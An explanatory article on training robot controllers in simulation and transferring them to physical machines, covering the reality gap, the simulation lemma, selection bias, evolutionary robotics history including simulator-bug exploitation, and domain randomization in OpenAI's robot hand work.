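# Training agents in simulation and deploying them on physical machines: repeated improvement and the reality gap

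## How agents are trained in simulation, and why the results may not carry over

A robot needs a controller, a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers can write one by hand from equations that describe the machine, or they can let a computer find one by trial and error, which for a walking robot means falling many thousands of times. In a simulator, a program that computes how the robot and its surroundings would move, those falls damage no hardware, and thousands of copies of the robot can run at once.

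The controller must then work on a physical machine. Roboticists call this step sim-to-real transfer, or zero-shot transfer if the controller gets no further training on the real robot. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) reports that walking controllers trained only in simulation now transfer routinely, while controllers that handle objects typically still need some real data. Transfer can fail because every simulator has errors, and training does not penalise a controller for relying on them.

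### A simulated robot learns to walk

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues taught a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and rough ground. They simulated thousands of ANYmals together on one large terrain. Fifty times per simulated second, a neural network receives measurements for each robot: how fast the body is moving and turning, the direction of gravity, the angle and speed of every joint, the network's previous output, and the height of the ground at 108 points around the body. The network outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller at the motor converts that angle into torque. This network is the policy, meaning the program that maps what the robot senses to what it does next.

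After every simulation step, the simulator also computes a reward, a single number that measures how well the robot did. Here the reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. The main ones reward the robot for moving at the commanded speed and in the commanded direction. Others subtract points for high torques, abrupt joint movements and knocks to the knees or shanks, and one rewards long steps because the result looks better. None of the terms describes a gait, so the robot has to learn the order in which its feet should land.

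Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. At the start, the network's weights are random and the robots fall over. The simulator restarts each robot when it falls, or after 20 simulated seconds so that it encounters new terrain. Once every robot has taken a few dozen time steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights to favour actions that led to more reward than it had predicted. The robots then continue with the updated policy. A robot that crosses its patch of terrain starts the next attempt on a harder one, and the stairs grow from 5 to 20 centimetres high as the difficulty increases. Rudin and colleagues repeat the update 1,500 times. With 98,304 time steps of experience per update, one of the batch sizes they tested, this amounts to about 34 days of robot time.

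The algorithm maximises the return, which is the total reward over time with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over many attempts, and γ (the discount factor) is a number a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, the weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the return depends mostly on roughly the next hundred steps, or two seconds for a robot that acts fifty times a second.

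### The inner loop, the outer loop and their costs

The repeated updates inside the simulator are the inner loop, and engineers repeat the whole training process in an outer loop. They train a policy, run it on hardware and discover that the simulator left out some physical effect or got a sensor wrong. They then correct the simulator and train again, repeating the process until the policy is reliable. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes this outer loop as the normal way of working in the field. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also ends its general recipe for transfer with adjusting the simulator to the real results and retraining.

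*Physical AI* describes a hypothetical fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site, the robots keep stalling as they pull, although their approach and grasp look right in the logs. The engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the drawer opens easily, so the simulated drawer most likely differs from the real one. They pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulation lacks. They add both to the simulation, fit them to the measurements, and retrain the policy while varying the damping and the catch around the fitted values. They then test the new policy on drawers not used in training, at that site and others.

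Training in simulation has become very fast. Rudin and colleagues report that earlier policies for walking on rough ground took 12 to 120 hours to train, and that OpenAI's policy for solving a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand took several months. They trained their own policies in under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty for uneven ground, on a single workstation's graphics processor (GPU). Seo and colleagues trained policies for humanoids, which have more joints and fall more easily, in 15 minutes on one consumer GPU, then ran the policies on two models of real robot.

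The newest figure comes from *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), in which a simulated humanoid learned to walk on mildly rough ground in 46 seconds using four data-centre GPUs, or in two and a half minutes using one. Start-up and compilation add between 20 seconds and about three minutes. The method trains a second network to predict the simulator's output and lets the policy practise inside that network, which produces steps about 65 times faster than the simulator. Bohlinger and Peters have so far tested the policies only in simulation, so the 46 seconds covers only the inner loop.

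Real trials have not become comparably faster or cheaper. A physical robot runs in real time, and *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) points out that trials need experts to run them and wear out expensive equipment. *Physical AI* describes one project in which 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to record 76,000 robot trajectories, and another in which a simulator produced 780,000 in 11 hours. When retraining takes a quarter of an hour, most of the time in each round of the outer loop probably goes into running the robot and working out why it failed.

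A robot can learn a simple enough task without a simulator. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, had a four-legged robot learn to walk in 20 minutes of real time, on flat ground, mulch, grass and a hiking trail. Rudin and colleagues' robots accumulate far more experience, about a month's worth. Learning without a simulator is harder when a task needs weeks of practice or an early mistake breaks something. Da and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, write that reinforcement learning stays mostly inside simulators because real data is scarce and bad actions can do harm.

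### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues separate two things that people often call "the gap." One is the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated world and the real one in how things move, the sensor readings, how the motors respond, and how engineers have put the system together. To measure the gap in motion, they take the situations that occur on the real robot, compare the simulator's prediction of the next state with the true distribution of next states, and average the discrepancy. They treat sensor readings the same way.

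The performance gap belongs to one particular policy:

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

The performance gap is the absolute difference between a policy's average return in the simulator and its average return on the real machine. The same formula works with success rates. A policy that opens 95% of drawers in simulation and 60% in real kitchens has a performance gap of 35 percentage points.

An engineer wants a policy with a high J_real. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of sim-to-real transfer as minimizing the performance gap, but that can't be the whole objective, since a policy that falls over immediately in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. The gap matters because J_sim is the measure available during training.

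A program that learns Go by playing against itself has no reality gap. The rules fit in a few lines of code and completely determine the position that follows each legal move, so the board works exactly the same way in practice as in competition, although an unfamiliar opponent can still cause trouble. By contrast, no one can write equally complete rules for how a robot's rubber foot interacts with wet gravel.

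The reality gap never closes for a physical robot, but Aljalbout and colleagues stress that it doesn't have to. A policy can transfer from an inaccurate simulator if it is robust to the errors, meaning that it performs about equally well with or without them. Feedback provides some of this robustness. ANYmal's policy reads the joint angles fifty times a second, so if a leg sinks further than the simulator would have predicted, the next command changes. Training can add more, as when Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot its own friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings, and pushed the robots every ten seconds, changing their speed by up to a metre per second in each horizontal direction. Their simulator doesn't contain the true friction of any particular floor, but a policy trained across the whole range can't depend on one value. This is the idea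 behind domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics or appearance during training.

Errors also matter more in some situations than in others. Aljalbout and colleagues cite experiments in which a model that was accurate mainly around high-reward situations gave better control than one fitted evenly across all situations. An engineer with a limited measurement budget would do well to focus on the situations that will occur under a good policy.

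### Where the simulator and the machine disagree

The most familiar errors are in dynamics, especially contact. Simulators usually treat bodies as perfectly rigid and model contact at a few points with a simplified law of friction. MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, also lets touching objects overlap very slightly because this makes the equations smoother and easier to solve. This is harmless for many tasks, but *Physical AI* warns that in a tight insertion, a simulated part can slide into place where the real part would jam. Incorrect physical parameters also cause errors. For example, if the simulated arm is lighter than the real one, the real arm overshoots or undershoots its target.

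People are especially hard to simulate. Simulators mostly represent them as simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions, so a policy can learn to rely on behaviour that no real person shows.

Real depth cameras fail to detect shiny and transparent surfaces, and their errors grow with distance and cluster at the edges of objects. Many simulators instead add the same random noise to every reading. When this mismatch causes a failure, the agent typically makes a sensible movement in the wrong place, such as a well-formed grasp that closes a few centimetres to the side of the cup.

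The policy's commands pass through several layers of electronics, the motors and their gears before the robot moves. In most simulators, the motor delivers the requested torque instantly and in exact proportion. Real motors lag, gears have play in them, and the manufacturer's firmware often filters or limits commands in ways the user can't inspect. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the resulting movement as jerky, delayed or unstable, and worst at high speed. This is a particular problem for a policy that balances by making quick, small corrections, because a late correction can push the robot further in the direction it is already falling.

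Some discrepancies come from how engineers assemble the system, so more accurate simulated physics would not remove them. Messages between the computer and the robot arrive late or go missing. Many real robots slow to a safe stop when they lose the connection, and many laboratories set up virtual walls that the arm may not cross. Simulators almost never include either feature, so policies are usually not trained to handle them. When a safety stop on hardware overrides a policy's commands, the robot may freeze or jerk.

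The last source is the test of success. A simulator might count a plug as inserted once it reaches the right depth. *Physical AI* describes an insertion that passes such a test but would not hold in a real fixture. The policy would fail even if the simulated physics were perfect, because training rewarded the wrong thing.

These causes need different fixes, so it helps to identify the cause before changing anything. Engineers can replay the same sequence of commands in the simulator and on the robot. If the motions differ, the error is in the simulated dynamics or motors. Engineers can then measure the robot and set the simulator's parameters to match (system identification), or train a residual model, a learned correction for errors that no parameter setting can remove. If the motions match but the robot still misses, the next things to check are the sensors and their delays. The only way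 to check for a faulty success test is to compare the episodes that the simulator counted as successes with what happens physically.

### How far a small error can spread

The simulation lemma is the standard mathematical answer to whether a nearly accurate simulator leaves only a small performance gap. It goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh in 2002.

Fix a policy π. Let both worlds use the same reward, with values between 0 and R_max. For every state and action, compare the simulator's probabilities for the next state with the real ones, and suppose they differ by at most ε in total variation. This means that no event exists to which the two assign probabilities more than ε apart. Then

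|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γ ε R_max / (1 − γ)²

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the lemma in an equivalent form, with a distance that is twice the total variation.

In the formula, ε is an upper bound on the probability of landing in the wrong state at each step. Landing there can at worst lose all later reward, which is worth at most R_max/(1 − γ). Because the error can recur at every step, summing over the discounted steps multiplies this loss by another 1/(1 − γ). The formula also includes a factor of γ because the loss begins one step after the error.

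With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, and the largest possible return is 100. So if a policy gets a perfect score in a simulator that is right to within one percentage point at every step, the lemma guarantees only that its real return is at least 1.

Part of this is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the usual argument lets a fresh share ε of the probability go wrong at each step, without noticing that some of it had gone wrong already. Over enough steps it misplaces more than all the probability there is. They track instead how much the two worlds still agree, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε)^t, and arrive at

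|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ R_max × [ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ]

For the same numbers this gives about 50 out of 100.

The bound cannot be tightened without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of worlds that reaches it exactly. In a robot version of this pair, the simulated robot stands forever and earns 1 at every step, while the real robot has a 1% chance at each step of falling and never getting up. The return is 100 in simulation and about 50 in reality. At fifty steps a second, the real robot stays up for only about two seconds on average, so an error of one percentage point per step is large.

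The discount factor strongly affects this bound. Seo and colleagues found 0.97 helpful for simple walking and 0.99 for following long human movements. At 0.97, the largest possible return is about 33, and the tighter bound allows a loss of about 8, or a quarter of the total, down from half. The bound improves because the lower discount factor gives less weight to what happens after the first second. A fall ten seconds in barely changes the return, though it matters as much to the robot's owner as an earlier fall.

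Total variation is also a strict measure of error for physics. If a deterministic simulator places a foot a tenth of a millimetre from where it really lands, the two predictions do not overlap and ε equals 1. Most working simulators would therefore fail the lemma's condition, including many that produce good walking robots. A version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) is closer to practice in that it replaces the worst error anywhere with the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. A simulator can then be badly wrong about a robot tumbling down a hillside without affecting the bound for a policy that never tumbles in simulation. The factor 1/(1 − γ)² remains, so doubling the horizon still quadruples the damage that a given error might do.

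### Picking the best of many policies

The lemma applies to a policy fixed in advance, but training selects the policy by its simulated score. This selection adds a bias of its own, and simple arithmetic shows how large it can be.

In a hypothetical example, engineers test 100 policies for opening drawers in simulation and keep the one with the highest score. Each policy truly succeeds 50% of the time, but the simulated scores have random errors that follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve as 5.015 standard deviations. By symmetry, the highest is on average half that distance, about 2.5 standard deviations, above the mean. The chosen policy therefore scores about 75% in simulation but succeeds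 50% of the time in reality. Its lead over the other policies is entirely luck, even though the simulator has no bias for or against any of them.

In practice, some policies are better than others. Suppose true success rates also vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, independently of the simulator's errors. The standard deviation of simulated scores rises to √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 points, and the best of 100 policies scores about 85%. True differences and simulator errors contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of the best policy's 35-point lead over the mean is real, and its true success rate is about 68%.

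In a smaller search over 10 policies drawn from the same population, the best policy lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, by Cook's figures. Its simulated score is about 72% and its real score about 61%.

| Policies tried | Winner's simulated success | Winner's real success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 72% | 61% |
| 100 | 85% | 68% |

Searching more candidates in a flawed simulator can improve real performance while widening the performance gap. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raised real performance by about 7 points, but it also widened the gap from 11 points to more than 17. An engineer who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that the larger search had produced a worse robot.

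The effect also occurs outside robotics. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest uncertain estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. They propose shrinking the estimates towards what one knew beforehand. In the drawer example, this means halving the winner's lead over the average, which turns 85% into the correct 68%. The correction requires knowing how large the simulator's errors are, and that takes real trials.

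Muratore and colleagues applied the argument to robot learning and called the effect simulation optimization bias. The true physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, are unknown, so the engineer draws n random sets of them and trains a policy to maximize the average return over those n simulated worlds. In expectation, this maximum overestimates the best average return any policy could achieve over the full range of worlds. The overestimate shrinks as n grows, which is a reason to train on many variations of the physics.

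The drawer example understates the problem by assuming that the simulator's errors are about the same size for every policy, however long the search goes on. Reinforcement learning moves step by step towards whatever raises the simulated score, rather than drawing policies at random. If the simulator has a fault that raises the score, such as a contact that returns more energy than it receives, the search tends to move towards that fault. The errors then grow as training continues, and real performance can fall while the simulated score is still rising. Muratore and colleagues warn that a policy that exploits such a fault can damage the robot. The simulated score rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting a fault, so engineers need trials on the machine, or at least in a second simulator without the same fault, to tell the difference.

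## Evolved robots and the first studies of the reality gap

Roboticists ran into the reality gap in the 1990s, long before reinforcement learning became the usual way to train a robot. Many of them worked in evolutionary robotics, where a computer breeds new controllers from the ones that score best. The controller is usually a small neural network, and researchers call its score its fitness.

The search starts with a population of perhaps a hundred controllers with random weights. A program runs each one in a simulator for several seconds and computes its fitness, for example the distance the robot covered. To produce offspring, the program copies the weights of controllers with high fitness, sometimes mixes the weights of two parents (crossover), and changes a few at random (mutation). The offspring replace controllers with low fitness, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of generations.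 The method needs only one number from each trial, and nobody has to work out why one controller did better than another.

### Creatures that stayed in the computer

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved the bodies and controllers of virtual creatures together. The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows block-built creatures that swim, jump and follow a light. Their genes describe the shape of each block, the joints between blocks and the network that drives the joints. Sims typically kept 300 creatures, let the best fifth survive each generation, and ran 50 to 100 generations. Some swimmers wagged a tail, others paddled with flippers, and long jointed ones wound through the water like snakes.

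The simulator modeled water only as a drag force on each moving surface, and the water itself never moved. A physical copy of the snake would have had to push against swirling fluid, which the simulator left out. Sims wanted animations, so he didn't need to build any of the creatures. The simulator still had to be sound, because errors could ruin the animations too.

### Faults in the physics engine

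*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved creatures exploiting simulator errors. Sims's first simulator used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each time step. This works well for slow movements, but errors add up in fast ones. Creatures that rapidly twitched a small body part gained energy from nowhere and shot through the water. When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own blocks together, triggering a bug in the collision code that threw the creatures into the air.

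Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected contact and pushed them out with a strong upward force. The robots used this free energy to vibrate across the floor. The researchers had to increase the damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and change the rule for the time step.

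In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, and the simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

Sims's first attempt to evolve walking failed for another reason. Fitness was average speed over the ground for ten seconds, and the winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A physical tower would fall the same way, so the fault was in the fitness measure, not the simulated physics. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

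A search finds these faults because selection depends only on the score, so speed gained from a bug counts as much as speed gained by swimming. The search also tests many candidates, about 24,000 in a run of 100 generations with 240 new creatures each. If one new creature in 10,000 triggered a certain bug by chance, the bug would turn up in about nine runs out of ten. Sims gave parents offspring in proportion to their fitness, so a creature ten times as fast as its rivals would leave about ten times as many offspring, and mutation would then refine the way they exploited the bug. Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the intended behaviour. A twitch may take only one joint, while paddling requires several limbs to move in the right order.

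Decades later, navigation agents trained by reinforcement learning profited in the same way from a simulator that let them slide along walls.

### How much noise a simulator needs

Few roboticists in the early 1990s trusted simulators. Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 of "a near certainty" that programs developed on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this at the University of Sussex in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995). They used the Khepera, a round robot 5.8 centimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how its motors and sensors responded, then fitted the equations of a two-dimensional simulator to the data.

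They evolved controllers for two tasks. In the first, the robot had to drive as fast and as straight as possible around a 50-centimetre square arena containing four cardboard cylinders. In the second, it had to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena. Each run started with 64 random networks and made a thousand fitness evaluations, each consisting of two trials of 20 simulated seconds. A run took between 40 minutes and an hour on a workstation of the time.

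For each task, the researchers compared three levels of random noise on the sensors and motors: none, the amount they had measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. They made five runs at each level for each task, 30 in all, and loaded the resulting networks onto the Khepera. They scored each network out of ten on how well it behaved in simulation and on how closely its behaviour on the real robot matched.

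| Task | Simulated noise | Quality in simulation | Match with reality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Doubled | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking light | Doubled | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective, and each average covers only five networks. Still, the measured level had the highest average on both marks in both tasks. One light-seeker scored 2 out of 10 for its match with reality, which lowers the last average, but the other four average only 6.25.

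One of the networks shows why the noise level mattered. It evolved in a simulation without noise and avoided obstacles by turning exactly ninety degrees every time, which took the simulated robot repeatedly around the room without a collision. The robot could sense nothing on one side, but this caused no collisions as long as every turn was exact. The real robot's turns were never exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off the route and hit things on its blind side.

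The light-seeker that performed badly had evolved in the simulator with doubled noise. It had a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both readings were slightly below the threshold for driving the wheels. In simulation, the heavy noise regularly pushed both readings over the threshold together, and the robot moved forward. On the real Khepera, with half the noise, it jittered from side to side, hardly advanced, and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The search had exploited the excess noise just as it would exploit a bug in the simulator.

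Noise also affects which controllers are selected. Without noise, a brittle controller can score extremely well from a lucky starting position. If there is too much noise, a controller gets very different scores when it repeats the same test, so selection depends partly on chance.

Jakobi and colleagues concluded that simulation could work for simple cases, but were cautious about generalizing beyond them. The Khepera has accurate motors and moves on a flat floor, so it is probably much easier to simulate than most robots.

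### Minimal simulations

If every new robot needed a more detailed simulator, building and running it might take longer than evolving on the real machine, which was already slow. Another group had taken 65 hours to evolve collision avoidance entirely on a physical Khepera robot. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, proposed simulating much less instead.

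The engineer first chooses the few interactions between robot and world that the behaviour needs, which Jakobi calls the base set. A usable simulator also contains features with no basis in reality, such as an arbitrary value that fills a gap in the model. These features, called implementation aspects, must vary randomly from one trial to the next. Fitness is an average over several trials, so a controller that depends on an implementation aspect will do badly in some trials and lose to one that ignores these aspects. The base set varies too, but only slightly, so that successful controllers can tolerate errors in the model.

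The variation has to occur between trials because a controller can also come to depend on noise at a constant level. The light-seeker depended on the heavy noise present in every trial, and it would have failed any trial with little noise.

Jakobi tested the method on a small memory task. A Khepera drives down the stem of a T-shaped maze, passes a light on its left or right, and must turn towards that same side at the junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code with two small tables of numbers, and it represented the maze as two separate straight corridors. When the robot reached the end of the first, it was turned by ninety degrees and placed in the middle of the second. To the robot's short-range sensors, this looks like arriving at a junction, except that there is a solid wall behind it where the opening should be. Jakobi therefore made the readings from that stretch of wall unreliable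 by setting them very high in some trials, low in others, and random in the rest. The corridor widths, starting angle and length of the lit section also changed between trials, and small random offsets altered the wheel speeds and sensor responses.

A successful network of ten neurons took around 1,000 generations to evolve. Jakobi estimates that this would have taken more than 17 months on a real robot, compared with four hours in the simulator. On the real Khepera, one such network made the correct turn in all 60 trials, 20 in each of three corridor widths. The narrowest corridor was 11 centimetres wide, although the simulated ones had never been narrower than 13. Sixty successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

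A second experiment used a robot with a camera, which had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square. An earlier group had evolved controllers for this task on the real robot in about 36 hours. These controllers were around 80% reliable under suitable lighting but failed completely under a set of flashing lamps. In Jakobi's simulation, which used a brightness scale from 0 to 15, a pixel showing a shape returned 14 or 15, a pixel showing the wall returned anything from 0 to 13, and a pixel showing the floor or ceiling could return any value. The simulation did not model the lamps, but controllers evolved under these loose rules steered the real robot to the triangle with the lamps flashing.

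Jakobi claims that a controller which is reliable in such a simulator will transfer, however crude the simulator is. The difficulty is in identifying every implementation aspect, because some are subtle. For example, if a sensor returns a value between 0 and 13, the way the simulator picks values within that range is an implementation aspect. Also, if the conditions vary too much, no reliable controller evolves.

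### Learning where the simulator is wrong

In a minimal simulation, the engineer decides beforehand which features a controller must not rely on. The transferability approach instead uses trials on the real robot to learn which behaviours the simulator predicts badly. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes the aim of this approach as making the optimization algorithm aware of the simulator's limits.

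The engineers run a few controllers both in the simulator and on the robot, and measure how much the two behaviours differ. They then fit a statistical model that predicts this difference from a short description of the simulated behaviour, which lets them estimate, without a real trial, how well any new controller would transfer. Evolution continues in the simulator with two objectives, high fitness and a small predicted difference, and the engineers occasionally test another controller on the robot to improve the model.

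Suppose gait A covers 2 metres in simulation with a predicted error of 1.2 metres, gait B covers 1.4 metres with an error of 0.1, and gait C covers 1.2 metres with an error of 0.3. The algorithm drops C because B goes farther and has a smaller error. It keeps both A, which goes farthest, and B, which has the smallest error. An ordinary search would have kept breeding from A because it considers only the distance covered in simulation, but an engineer choosing a gait for the physical robot would pick B.

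Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested the method in 2013 on navigation with the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and on walking with a four-legged robot that had eight motors. In both cases, about ten trials on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that performed well and transferred. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) then used the approach to evolve a collection of walking gaits in a single run.

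Ten trials can guide a search through thousands of candidates only if similar behaviours have similar errors. The method also does not correct the simulator, so the search will avoid a gait that the simulator predicts badly, even if that gait would work best on the real robot.

### What later robots inherited

Evolution is no longer the usual way to train a walking robot. It learns from one score per trial, while reinforcement learning uses the reward at every time step. Evolved networks have also continued to perform poorly on real robots. IRIDIA, a robotics laboratory in Brussels, reports a comparison of popular methods for evolving controllers for robot swarms. Most did well in simulation, but on real robots the differences between them almost vanished and none gave satisfactory results.

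Jakobi's use of randomness has lasted much better, and domain randomization is a later, related method. The ANYmal training keeps Jakobi's distinction between what varies across trials (friction) and what varies within them (sensor noise). It does not keep his minimal simulator, since with fast graphics processors there is less need to reduce the model to a few tables.

Fewer engineers now search for behaviours that the simulator already predicts well. *20 Years of Reality Gap*, a short paper on simulators in evolutionary robotics, argues that a simulator should estimate its confidence in each fitness value, so that a search can avoid behaviours the simulator models badly. In today's outer loop, engineers correct the simulator instead. This takes more work per trial, but they can also use the corrected simulator to train the next policy, including on movements that the transferability approach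 would have avoided.

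## A robot hand that turned a block and a Rubik's Cube

In May 2017, the AI company OpenAI began trying to train a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. A simulated hand could solve it by July 2017. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the physical hand could still only turn a plain block in July 2018. It took until 2019 to solve the cube.

The team relied mainly on domain randomization. They varied far more parameters at once than Jakobi had in his minimal simulations and trained much larger neural networks.

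### Random images and random physics

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Their simulated images were deliberately unrealistic. Every surface had a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern, and the lights, the camera position and the other objects on the table changed from image to image. They hoped that, with enough variety in training, the network would treat a real photograph as just another variation.

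On real webcam images, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. A robot arm that relied on its estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some on very cluttered tables. Variety in the training scenes was necessary for this accuracy, which fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. When the real table had stray objects on it, a network trained without them was off by about 7 centimetres, compared with about 2 for one trained with them.

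Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues did the same for physics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017). Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. Before each simulated attempt, they drew new values for 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times its normal value), the puck's friction and the height of the table.

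Write μ for one complete set of simulator parameters, ρ for the distribution from which training draws them, and J_μ(π) for the average return of policy π in the simulator with parameters μ. Ordinary training maximizes J_μ(π) for a single μ. Domain randomization maximizes the average over the whole distribution:

J_DR(π) = E_{μ∼ρ}[ J_μ(π) ]

This formula does not include the real robot, so training on it helps only if the real robot behaves roughly like some of the worlds that ρ produces. Because the objective is an average, a policy can also score well while failing completely in rare worlds. Suppose policy A scores 100 in nine worlds out of ten and 0 in the tenth, while policy B scores 85 in all of them. Training would select A because its average is 90, but B would do better if the real machine resembles the tenth world.

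Peng and colleagues compared four policies on the real arm. The policy trained without randomization also did badly in simulation because the simulated tests used randomized worlds.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomization, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
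| Randomization, learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The effect of randomization is clear even from so few trials. The advantage of memory is less certain, since the difference between 25 successes in 28 trials and 8 in 12 could be due to chance.

The team also retrained the best policy with some parameters held fixed. Success on the real robot fell from 89% to 64% with the masses of the arm segments fixed, to 48% with the puck's friction fixed, to 29% with the time between commands fixed, and to 25% without sensor noise. Delays and noise seem to have mattered more for this task than the masses of the arm.

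### Turning a block in the hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints pulled by tendons. The hand had to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation without dropping it, whereas pushing a puck carries little risk of a drop. After each success it got a new target, until it dropped the block, went 80 seconds without a success, or reached 50 successes in a row.

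About twelve times a second, the policy chose how far to move each joint. Its reward was the reduction in the angle between the block and the target, plus 5 for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. Motion-capture cameras tracked the fingertips and, in most trials, the block. In the other trials, a second network estimated the block's position from three ordinary cameras.

The simulator applied torque directly to the joints, leaving out the tendons, and treated the soft fingertips as rigid. The team measured what they could on the real hand and then randomized around those values:

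| Property | Variation between attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the block and hand parts | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |
| Limits of joint movement | Random shift, typically about 9 degrees |
| Gravity, in each direction | Random shift, typically about 0.4 m/s² |

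The researchers simulated noisy measurements, delays and play in the motors, small random forces on the block, and moments when the motion capture lost a marker. For the network that processed camera images, they varied the lighting, materials and camera positions.

The team did not give the policy the readings from the hand's touch sensors. Each sensor measures the pressure of a fluid inside the fingertip. That pressure also changes with temperature and air pressure, and the team saw no good way to simulate this.

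To find out which variations mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies and ran each ten times on the real hand. They alternated between the policies so that wear on the hand would affect all of them equally.

| Training | Median successes in a row, real hand |
| --- | --- |
| All randomizations | 13 |
| No noise in the measurements | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical parameters | 2 |
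| No delays, motor play or other added effects | 2 |
| No randomization | 0 |

The fully randomized policy reached a median of 50 successes in simulation, the maximum possible, so a large gap remained between simulation and the real hand. Its real runs also varied widely, from 1 success to 50. A common failure was dropping the block while tilting the wrist down. A policy trained with that wrist joint locked had a median of 28.5 on the real hand.

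### Why memory helps

Suppose in half the simulated worlds, a command to bend a finger by 10 degrees moves it the full 10, while in the other half friction stops it at 5. A policy that receives only the current positions of the fingers and block cannot distinguish these worlds. It has to send the same command in both, which will be too strong for one or too weak for the other. A policy with memory can compare its last command with the movement that followed and adjust the next one.

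The OpenAI team gave their policy a memory by using a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers forward from each time step to the next. Physical parameters such as friction and block size stay the same throughout an attempt, so a network that stores information about them can earn more reward later. Training therefore favours networks that do this, even though the team did not program the policy to estimate these parameters. After five seconds of simulated handling, the numbers in memory were enough to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. A policy with memory can thus measure and use the differences between trials, which Jakobi's evolved controllers were meant to ignore.

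On the real hand, the policy with memory had a median of 13 successes, compared with 3.5 or less for two versions without it. Andrychowicz and colleagues ran these tests at different times, which weakens the comparison. When OpenAI later ran the same policy with memory on its updated hand, the median was 2. Irpan (2019), in a blog post about the project, wrote that "robot hardware is terrible to work with." The hand broke often, and each repair could change how it moved.

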